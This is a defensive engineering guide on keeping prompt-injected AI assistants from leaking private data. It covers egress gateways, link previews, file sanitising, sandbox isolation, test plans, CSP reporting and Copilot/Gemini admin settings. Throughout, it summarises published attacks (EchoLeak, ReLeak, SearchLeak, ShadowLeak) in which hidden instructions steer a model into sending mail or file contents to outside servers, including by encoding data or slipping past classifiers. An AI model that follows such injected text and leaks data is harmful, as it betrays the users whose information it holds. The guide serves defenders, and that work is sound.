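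An employer's network controls couldn't have caught the leak, because the traffic never crossed the employer's network. Radware, which was also promoting a product for protecting agents, recommends removing hidden text from emails before the agent reads them, though it considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's goals. Such monitoring may catch attacks that a fixed rule misses, but unlike a limit on destinations, it depends on judging intent, and the attack worked by making a leak look like part of the user's task.

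### Chat programs that preview links

Link previews in a chat program can let an assistant compromised by prompt injection leak data without the user clicking a link, because the preview service opens the link as soon as the assistant posts it.

The assistant's developer can't put a CSP or a destination list on another company's preview service, but can sometimes turn previews off. In Slack's API, a bot can do this for each message by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false`. The application, rather than the model, should set these values, because a steered model might turn previews back on.

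These settings apply only to the original message. If a colleague copies the link into another channel, Slack may preview it there, so the sanitizer must still remove untrusted addresses before the assistant posts its answer.

Some messaging apps build link previews on the sender's device instead of on a server. The app then makes the request, but a CSP on the assistant's web page still doesn't apply to it. A company that builds its own chat program can preview only links that a person typed, and can build previews of internal documents from its own records without opening their links.

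### One gateway for outgoing requests

The closest server-side counterpart to a CSP is an egress proxy, a server that makes or forwards every outside request from the assistant's tools and refuses any destination the company hasn't listed.

A firewall rule outside the tool should allow it to connect only to the gateway and to the internal services it needs. Developers often configure a proxy in the tool's own settings, but without the firewall rule, code that ignores those settings can connect directly.

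Each tool should have its own list of destinations. With one shared list, a file converter could contact every service that any other tool uses. For the example panel, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the assistant | Permitted destination | What it may send |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery tool | `api.carrier.example/track` | A tracking number |
| Calendar tool | `calendar.mail.example` | Event details, with the user's approval for outside guests |
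| Web tool | Addresses that were already public | No added text |
| File converter | None | Nothing |
| Code sandbox | None | Nothing |

The third column matters because a permitted service can still pass data to an outsider. For example, a calendar invitation goes to any guest the model lists. The delivery tool should accept only a tracking number in the expected format from the model and build the rest of the request in ordinary code. If the model could supply the full URL, a prompt injection could cause it to include the contents of the user's emails.

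Permitted services may also store data for many customers. An attacker could hide an access key for their own account in an email, and the assistant might then use the key to upload files to that account on a host the gateway allows. To prevent this, the gateway should remove any credentials from a tool's request and attach the company's own.

A request would pass through these steps:

```
When a tool requests an address:
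    identify the tool by its own credential
    put the address into its final form
    refuse unless the scheme, host, port and path are on its list
    refuse unless the contents have the expected form
    look up the host's numerical address
    refuse if that address is inside the company's network
    connect to the numerical address just checked

If the response is a redirect:
    repeat every step with the new address
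```

The check on internal addresses guards against an older problem, server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send a request to an address the outsider chooses. TechRadar uses that term for Bing's part in SearchLeak. Developers usually guard against SSRF to keep outsiders from reaching private systems, such as the service that gives a cloud server its credentials. A service that blocks requests to internal addresses can still relay data to an attacker's server, because that server has a public address.

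The gateway should connect to the same IP address that it checked. If it looks up the name again, the domain's owner could return a harmless public address for the check and an internal one for the connection. The tools also shouldn't be able to look up names themselves, since a lookup alone can carry data out. If the gateway looks up a name only after approving the host, it never sends a lookup for an unlisted host.

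Repeating the checks after a redirect catches requests that a permitted service forwards to an unlisted host. The gateway should also drop the company's credential when the host changes, or the new host would receive it. For tools that call a fixed service, the simplest rule is to refuse redirects. A tool like this will stop working if its service moves, but a developer can then check the new address before adding it.

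### What a gateway can check that a browser can't

A gateway can apply more detailed rules than a CSP if it receives the whole request. But most web traffic is encrypted, and when a tool opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, the proxy can usually read only the host and port. It could permit connections to `api.carrier.example` but couldn't ensure that the tool sends only tracking numbers.

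The gateway can check the rest if the tool sends it the request over an internal connection and the gateway then makes the outside connection. This puts private data in the gateway's memory and possibly its logs, which need the same protection as the mail. Logging only the tool, the host, the size and the decision reduces that risk, but leaves investigators with less evidence after a leak.

| | Browser with a CSP | Outgoing gateway |
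|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Those the page makes | Those from every server forced to use it |
| Query in the address | Ignored when matching the policy | Can check it if it receives the full request |
| Contents of an upload | Not checked | Can check them if it receives the full request |
| Who made the request | The page | The tool, and the conversation if the application supplies a label |
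| Redirects | Checks the new host but ignores its path | Can check the whole new address |
| Clicked links | Not covered | Not covered |
| A permitted host that acts as a relay | Can't follow the data further | Can't follow it either, unless the relay also uses the gateway |

The two controls therefore cover different requests, and an assistant that displays answers and uses tools needs both. In ReLeak's image route, a gateway for Copilot's tools would have had nothing to check, because the user's browser sent the first request. A gateway in front of Bing's image service could have checked the second request, but an ordinary destination list wouldn't suit a service that collects pictures from the whole web. Microsoft could instead have made the service return only stored copies when a Copilot page requested a picture.

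Someone also has to maintain the gateway, adding each new tool and updating the rules when an outside service changes. A fault in the gateway can stop every tool at once. Refusing requests during a fault is safer than letting them through, because otherwise an attacker could turn off the control by overloading the gateway. The assistant can still answer from material it already has.

### Web research with private data

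A web tool is the hardest part to restrict because users want it to open sites that aren't on an allowlist. The gateway also can't reliably detect private data in requests. It might recognise a phone number or a phrase from an email, but the model can encode either one before sending it, as the agent did in ShadowLeak.

The safer approach is to control which information the web tool receives. One design does the web research first and reads private material afterwards:

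```
Step 1: research
    the web tool receives the user's question
    it may open public pages
    it has no access to mail, files or memory

Step 2: private material
    the application closes the web tool
    the assistant reads the research and the user's mail
    it writes the answer
```

ShadowLeak's hidden email couldn't have made the agent send anything out under this design, because the agent would have lost its web access before reading the inbox. A malicious web page could still influence the answer, so the panel would need its CSP and sanitizer. The application also has to keep the web tool disabled for the rest of the conversation, or a follow-up question would give the agent web access again after it has read the inbox.

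The user's question can itself be confidential. If she asks whether her company should buy a particular competitor, the tool's searches might reveal something about her question to every site it contacts. The application can show her the exact search terms before sending them. A search company under contract is usually a safer recipient than an unknown site, but it still receives the terms.

This order doesn't work when the assistant needs the email to know what to research. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to find the suppliers named in a message and compare their prices. The application could extract the company names in a fixed format, show them to her and send only the approved names to a separate web tool. An injection could still replace one name with another, so she would need to read the list, which is reasonable for a few names but would be tedious for 50.

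If an assistant must open pages after reading private material, OpenAI's rule for public addresses is a weaker fallback. The rule works better with saved copies of the pages.

### Removing outside references from generated files

The assistant's own gateway can't block a request that another service makes after the assistant saves a file. ReLeak's file route used such a request. Developers can't change how Microsoft processes OneDrive files in the background, so the application has to clean each file before uploading it.

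Searching only a file's visible text can miss addresses. Modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are compressed folders of smaller files, and some of these list outside pictures, templates and data sources that never appear on the page. Excel formulas can also fetch addresses. A PDF can contain links, forms that submit data and references to other files.

| Item in the generated file | What to do |
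|---|---|
| Picture stored in the file | Keep |
| Picture at an outside address | Fetch an approved copy and store it in the file, or remove it |
| Outside template or data source | Remove |
| Formula that fetches an address | Replace it with a fixed value, or remove it |
| Ordinary link | Keep only if the application supplied the address |
| PDF form that submits data | Remove |

Ordinary links need a strict rule because a service may open them without a click. The application should delete an untrusted address rather than leave it as plain text, just as it should in the assistant's answers.

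As with the sanitizer for answers, the safest method is to have the model supply plain data, such as headings, paragraphs and table values, and let ordinary code build the file. That code can leave out externally hosted images, macros and data connections. Users lose some features, including spreadsheets that update from the web, but a company can offer those through a reviewed template with fixed destinations.

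Converting an HTML report to PDF can also leak data, because the server may load every image in the report. Some converters use a headless browser, and a CSP in the report would restrict those loads. Cutting off the converter's network access is simpler and also covers converters that don't use a browser. The report can embed any images it needs in its HTML.

The application should clean the file after conversion, because the converter may add its own links. It should clean the file again if the assistant edits it. Uploaded files need similar care when a server converts them for the model to read, since an outside sender may have put links in them.

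### Keeping the code sandbox off the network

A code sandbox for office work rarely needs internet access. The application can copy a spreadsheet into the sandbox, run code to calculate the totals, and copy the result out. If the code needs today's exchange rates, a separate tool can fetch them through the gateway and put them in a file before the code runs.

The restriction has to be enforced outside the sandbox, because a setting inside it fails if the model's code gets past the barrier protecting that setting. Researchers broke out of code sandboxes in Copilot and Copilot Cowork in 2026. Even if code gains full control of the sandbox, the surrounding network should therefore refuse its traffic, including web requests, name lookups and connections to other internal services.

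Software packages are a common reason to make an exception. Python programs often depend on libraries that developers normally download from a public collection, but an attacker may be able to publish a package there or send data out through requests to it. The company can install the usual libraries in advance. If users need others, an internal copy of the collection can supply them, provided it never responds to a sandbox request by fetching a missing package from the public collection, since that would relay the request outside.

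Each conversation should also get a new sandbox that the application deletes afterwards. Otherwise, code from one conversation could leave data or a running program for the next. After the deletion, users who return to old work have to upload their files again, unless the application stores the files separately and copies them into the new sandbox.

Finally, the output can carry private data past the network block. Code could create a spreadsheet that links to an outside image, and another server might fetch that image after the sandbox is gone. The application should accept only the file types it expects and clean them like any other generated file. A picture of a chart is easier to make safe than an HTML version, because the application can redraw the picture in a simple format and discard everything else.

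## Testing the controls and judging a product

A developer can test most of these controls without finding a working prompt injection, by assuming that an attacker already controls what the model writes. She replaces the model with a stub, a small program that returns text she has chosen, and records every request that follows.

A real model may refuse a malicious instruction but follow a reworded version, so a refusal doesn't show whether the policy or the sanitizer works. Replacing the model with a stub tests only the fixed rules, which Microsoft calls deterministic defences. Classifiers and model training need separate tests with many different injections.

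A run could look like this:

```
Before the run:
    set up test servers that the company owns, and log every visit
    send one request on purpose from each client
    check that the logs recorded it

For each case:
    the stub returns text with an address on a test server
    the address contains a marker that no other case uses
    the client displays the answer
    the tester clicks anything that is still a link

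After the run:
    search every log for the markers
```

The test includes a deliberate request because an empty log may only mean that the recording failed. The tester needs the test servers' access logs, the browser's network record and the outgoing gateway's log. She also needs the log of the test domain's name server, since a name lookup can carry data by itself. She should keep recording for at least a day, because a background service may open a link in a saved file after the conversation has ended, as in ReLeak. The unique markers let her trace these late requests to the right case.

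The stub should also request tool calls and files. For example, it can ask the web tool to fetch an address that isn't on the allowlist, or save a document that contains an external image. To test the code sandbox, the tester can run her own program that attempts a web request, a DNS lookup and a connection to an internal service.

### A worked test plan

For the example panel, the plan for displayed answers combines four lists:

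| What varies | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Markup | Image, reference-style image, HTML image tag, HTML frame tag, link, reference-style link | 6 |
| Client | Browser panel, desktop program with a built-in browser view, phone app that draws answers itself, support staff's log viewer | 4 |
| Display stage | Streaming, final | 2 |
| Destination | Unlisted host, permitted host, permitted host that redirects to an unlisted one | 3 |

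This makes 6 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 144 cases. The tester works on a copy of the product and adds a test server to its allowlist as the permitted host. In this panel, the application supplies every picture and link, so an address the model wrote should never cause a request. Any marker in a log is therefore a failure, even if the request went to a permitted host.

The tester can drop 60 of these cases:

- The log viewer shows only finished answers, so it has no streaming stage. This removes 6 × 3 = 18 cases.
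- The redirecting address is on the same permitted host as the ordinary one, and a sanitizer that removes one should remove the other. This removes the other 42 redirect cases and leaves 84.

Redirects still need to be tested, but with the sanitizer turned off. Otherwise the sanitizer removes the address before the browser can request it, and a pass doesn't show whether the CSP would have blocked the request. The browser applies the CSP to the request regardless of the markup that produced it, so the three ways of writing an image count as one. These tests leave out links, because a CSP doesn't cover clicks, and the phone app, because it doesn't enforce a CSP. That leaves two kinds of request, three clients and two destinations (the unlisted host and the redirect), which adds 12 cases for a total of 96.

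In the redirect cases, the permitted host will receive the first request, and the test passes if the unlisted host receives nothing.

The streaming cases are still needed after the final ones pass, because SearchLeak's safeguard worked on every finished answer but failed during streaming. The stub should send its text in pieces and pause for a few seconds before the last one, so that a request sent too early is easy to see. It should also vary where it cuts the text. An image written in 60 characters can be cut in two at 59 places, so these cases are much easier to test with a script than by hand.

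*EchoLeak* recommends turning each failure into a regression test that runs after every later change. Past attacks on other products can supply the first few tests.

### Report-only policies and violation reports

A test plan covers only the cases its writer thought of. To find out what a new policy would block in daily use, a developer can first send it in a different header:

```
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only:
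    default-src 'none';
    img-src static.chat.example/icons/;
    report-to csp
```

With a report-only content security policy, the browser loads everything as before and reports what the policy would have blocked. A page can have an enforced policy and a stricter report-only one at the same time, so a developer can test a change without loosening the enforced one.

Dropbox's *[CSP] On Reporting and Filtering* explains that the company ran its policy in report-only mode for months before it began blocking. That made sense for a large website full of old scripts, but months without an enforced `img-src` would leave an assistant exposed to the zero-click image attack. The developer usually knows which images the panel needs, so she can enforce `img-src` at once and keep report-only mode for scripts and styles.

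Dropbox also received so many irrelevant reports that it found the standard reporting unusable. Most came from browser extensions that insert scripts into the page. Dropbox cannot control those extensions, so it called the goal of no more reports "unreachable". Csper's *Filtering the Crap, Content Security Policy (CSP) Reports* lists other sources of irrelevant reports, including advertisements, malware, and company proxies and internet providers that alter pages.

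Some of this noise is easy to filter. In *Bug 149000*, Nicolas H. (2015) complained to the makers of Safari's browser engine about reports whose source address began with `safari-extension://`. A server can discard those reports on arrival. CentralCSP's *CSP violations* warns against reducing the noise by allowing the reported host. An assistant's developer who did that could add the attacker's server to the allowlist.

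A report of a blocked image from an unknown host deserves a closer look than a report of a blocked script. Extensions insert images too, but if the panel displays only its own pictures, the report may mean that an injection got past both the model's defences and the sanitizer. The team can match the time of the report to a conversation and find the email or page the assistant had read.

The browser reports only policy violations, so a request to a permitted host produces no report, even if the host then passes the data to an outsider. The attacks on Superhuman and through SearchLeak would have produced no reports when they sent data to a permitted host. Access logs fill part of this gap for permitted hosts that the company runs. For example, a host that serves only fixed icons should never receive a long query, so one such request is enough to start an investigation. The company has no such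 logs for hosts that belong to Google or Microsoft.

Some browser versions don't send violation reports through the current reporting method. According to Web Platform DX's *CSP violation reports*, Chrome has supported it since 2019, Safari since March 2025 and Firefox since March 24, 2026. The older `report-uri` directive covers earlier versions.

### What to test again

The stub makes it cheap to repeat the tests, and most changes affect only part of the plan:

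| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or changed allowlist entry | The 12 cases without the sanitizer, and the vetting of that host |
| A new Markdown parser, sanitizer or diagram add-on | All 84 display cases |
| A new client, or a new version of the phone app | Every case for that client |
| A new tool or file type | The tool, file and sandbox tests |
| A new model | The injection tests, since the display tests don't use the model |
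| No change for a month | The relay and redirect checks on hosts that other companies run |

The last row is needed because another company can add a link previewer to a permitted host without telling anyone. *EchoLeak* advises testing before and after each release of a new feature or data source. Testing after release can catch settings that differ between the test copy and the live product, such as a header that a proxy removes.

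Domain ownership can also change without any action by the developer, as Salesforce's lapsed domain showed. A script can check it every night:

```
Read the policy from the live page, not from the source code
For each host, including the domain behind each wildcard:
    look up the domain's public registration record
    warn the owner if it expires within 60 days
    warn if the registrar or name servers have changed
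    if the host name is an alias for a cloud service:
        warn if the company no longer has that account
Warn about any entry without a named owner or a review date
```

Registration records often hide the owner's name, so for its own domains the company can compare the list with its registrar account instead. For other companies' domains, a change of registrar or name servers is only a hint, and someone has to find out why it happened. Reading the live policy matters because the browser enforces the header it receives, which may still contain an entry that a developer deleted from the code.

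### What a customer can change

A company that buys a hosted assistant can't edit its CSP or sanitizer, and usually can't install a stub. It mostly controls what the assistant reads. An administrator can still test the product by asking the assistant to show an image from a server the company owns, then checking that server's log. A request in the log proves a flaw, but an empty log is only weak evidence that the controls work, because the model may have refused.

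**Outside email.** Microsoft now lets administrators exclude external email from Copilot's answers with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule. DLP rules detect sensitive or risky content and restrict what people or programs can do with it. itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's notice, dates the preview from June 2026 and the general release from late January to late February 2027. The rule is off by default.

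This rule could have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot would never have read the email. It doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a simple test of the rule that blocks external email, in which the administrator sends herself a message with a distinctive title from an outside account and then asks Copilot about it. The rule also hides messages that arrived before she turned it on, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question. Copilot treats a sender as external if the domain isn't registered to the customer's own Microsoft 365 account, so this includes sister companies with separate accounts.

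The rule is a major restriction, since an employee can no longer ask Copilot what a supplier promised about delivery dates. Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives, through an administrative unit (a defined group of accounts). But Microsoft states in its documentation that DLP rules for Copilot don't support administrative units. An administrator should therefore run the email test on one account inside the group and one outside it.

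A sensitivity label marks a file or email with a level such as "Highly Confidential", and a DLP rule can stop Copilot from using the contents of anything with that label. This limits what an attacker can steal by steering the assistant, if people label their files. Copilot may still cite the item, so a revealing file name can appear in an answer.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or email sent before January 1, 2025, and changes to it can take up to four hours to apply. The same page says that, among files, it covers only those in SharePoint and OneDrive, but a later notice in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* extends it to files stored anywhere, including on the user's own machine.

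Other DLP rules check prompts for card numbers and similar data, and stop Copilot from answering or searching the web if they find any. They check only the text a user types, not uploaded files. They can prevent an employee's mistake, but in an injection attack the card number comes from a retrieved email, which these rules don't check.

**Web access.** Since late 2024, administrators have been able to turn off Copilot's web search for chosen users or groups (Microsoft, *MC910984*, 2024). Users have their own switch, but the administrator's setting takes precedence. Turning off web search closes one route by which data can leave the company, because Copilot writes its own search terms and may include information from company files. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about her manager, and Copilot looks up the manager's name internally and sends it to Bing.

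Microsoft's *MC1411435* (2026) describes a weaker control that excludes up to 1,000 domains from Copilot's web results. It is useful against unreliable sites, but an attacker can register a domain that isn't on the list.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* (2026) describes a preview feature that stops people from sharing SharePoint and OneDrive files with named outsiders. Like the list of excluded websites, it blocks only what someone has thought to list. SharePoint's option to allow sharing only with approved domains is safer, though someone has to add each new partner. Anthropic's switch for outside sharing of Claude artifacts is simpler than either.

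The table compares these settings against the published attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It assumes that each setting works as documented and also covers Copilot's search page.

| Setting | EchoLeak and ReLeak, which began with an email | SearchLeak, which began with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude outside email | Stops them | Hides login codes from outside services, but not internal mail |
| Exclude labelled items | Protects the contents of those items | Protects the contents of those items |
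| Turn off web search | Doesn't close the published routes | Doesn't close the published route |
| Restrict outside sharing | No effect | No effect |

Google also offers DLP rules for Gemini. According to Google, they scan the Workspace data and linked sources behind a prompt and can keep Gemini away from sensitive content, but only in certain editions, mainly enterprise and education. Google describes the rules as selecting data by sensitivity, so they wouldn't by themselves exclude a harmless-looking email from a stranger. According to Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files*, Google also applies its ban on downloading, printing and copying a Drive file when Gemini tries to open it.

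According to May 2025 slides hosted by Promevo, a Google partner, administrators can also turn Gemini off in individual apps, disconnect the Gemini app from Workspace data and restrict which devices may use it.

Connectors need the same review in any product. Each one gives the assistant more data to read and often another service it can send data to, so an administrator should turn off any that nobody uses.

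### Reading the audit log

Audit logs help a company work out what an attacker could have reached, though they can't stop a leak. According to Microsoft, a Copilot record lists the user, the time, the app and the files or emails that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. It also shows whether Copilot used web search and whether Microsoft's classifier detected an injection in a particular item. For other companies' AI apps, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days.

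The record of Copilot events doesn't contain the full conversation. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, Microsoft published a guide in June 2026 that directs investigators to separate tools, Purview eDiscovery and DSPM for AI, for the text of prompts and answers. Microsoft considers a jailbreak warning a possible sign of an attack, not proof. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, though an automated task can look the same.

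The absence of a warning proves even less, because EchoLeak's email got past the classifier that produces the warnings. The log is more useful after a vendor announces a flaw. An investigator can search for conversations in which Copilot read both an outside email and a confidential file, then read the text of only those conversations. For attacks like SearchLeak, Varonis advises looking for links to Copilot's search page that contain HTML tags. These links may appear in a company's email or web traffic logs.

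Administrators should also test the audit log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes how Zack Korman found a way to make Copilot use a SharePoint file without a proper record of that file. Microsoft has fixed this, but an administrator can check for similar gaps by asking Copilot about a known file in several ways and seeing whether each record names it.

### Questions for a vendor

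A vendor's description of its design is a start, but Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences gives no test results, and a documented control can still fail, as the sandbox's network block did in ReLeak. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence that each control works:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What happens if the model writes an outside image or link? | Results from tests that bypass the model, for every client, during streaming and afterwards |
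| Which hosts does the CSP permit? | A short list of exact hosts, with a reason for each and a check for relays |
| Can generated files, previews or code contact outside servers? | The control outside the tool that blocks them, and the date and result of the last test |
| What can the assistant do after it reads outside text? | Actions that ordinary code blocks, listed separately from those the model should refuse |
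| What can a link to the assistant make it do? | Nothing until the user acts on the page |
| Which settings can we change? | The default, the licence each setting needs and the content it doesn't cover |
| What do the logs record? | Items read, tools used and outgoing requests, with how long the vendor keeps them |
| How did you handle your last three reported leaks? | Dates for the report, the first protective step and the full fix, and the related flaws the vendor looked for |

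The public record is most informative on the last question. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features within days, while Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak's image route. A large product takes longer to repair, so a buyer should also ask what the vendor turned off in the meantime.

"We train the model to resist injection" is a weak answer to any of these questions, and so is a certificate that doesn't mention the assistant. A vendor may reasonably keep some details of its filters secret, but it has no good reason to withhold its CSP, because every user's browser receives it. A buyer can open the assistant during a trial, read the header in the browser's developer tools and compare it with the vendor's list. If the header contains wildcards or unlisted hosts, the buyer should ask about them before signing.
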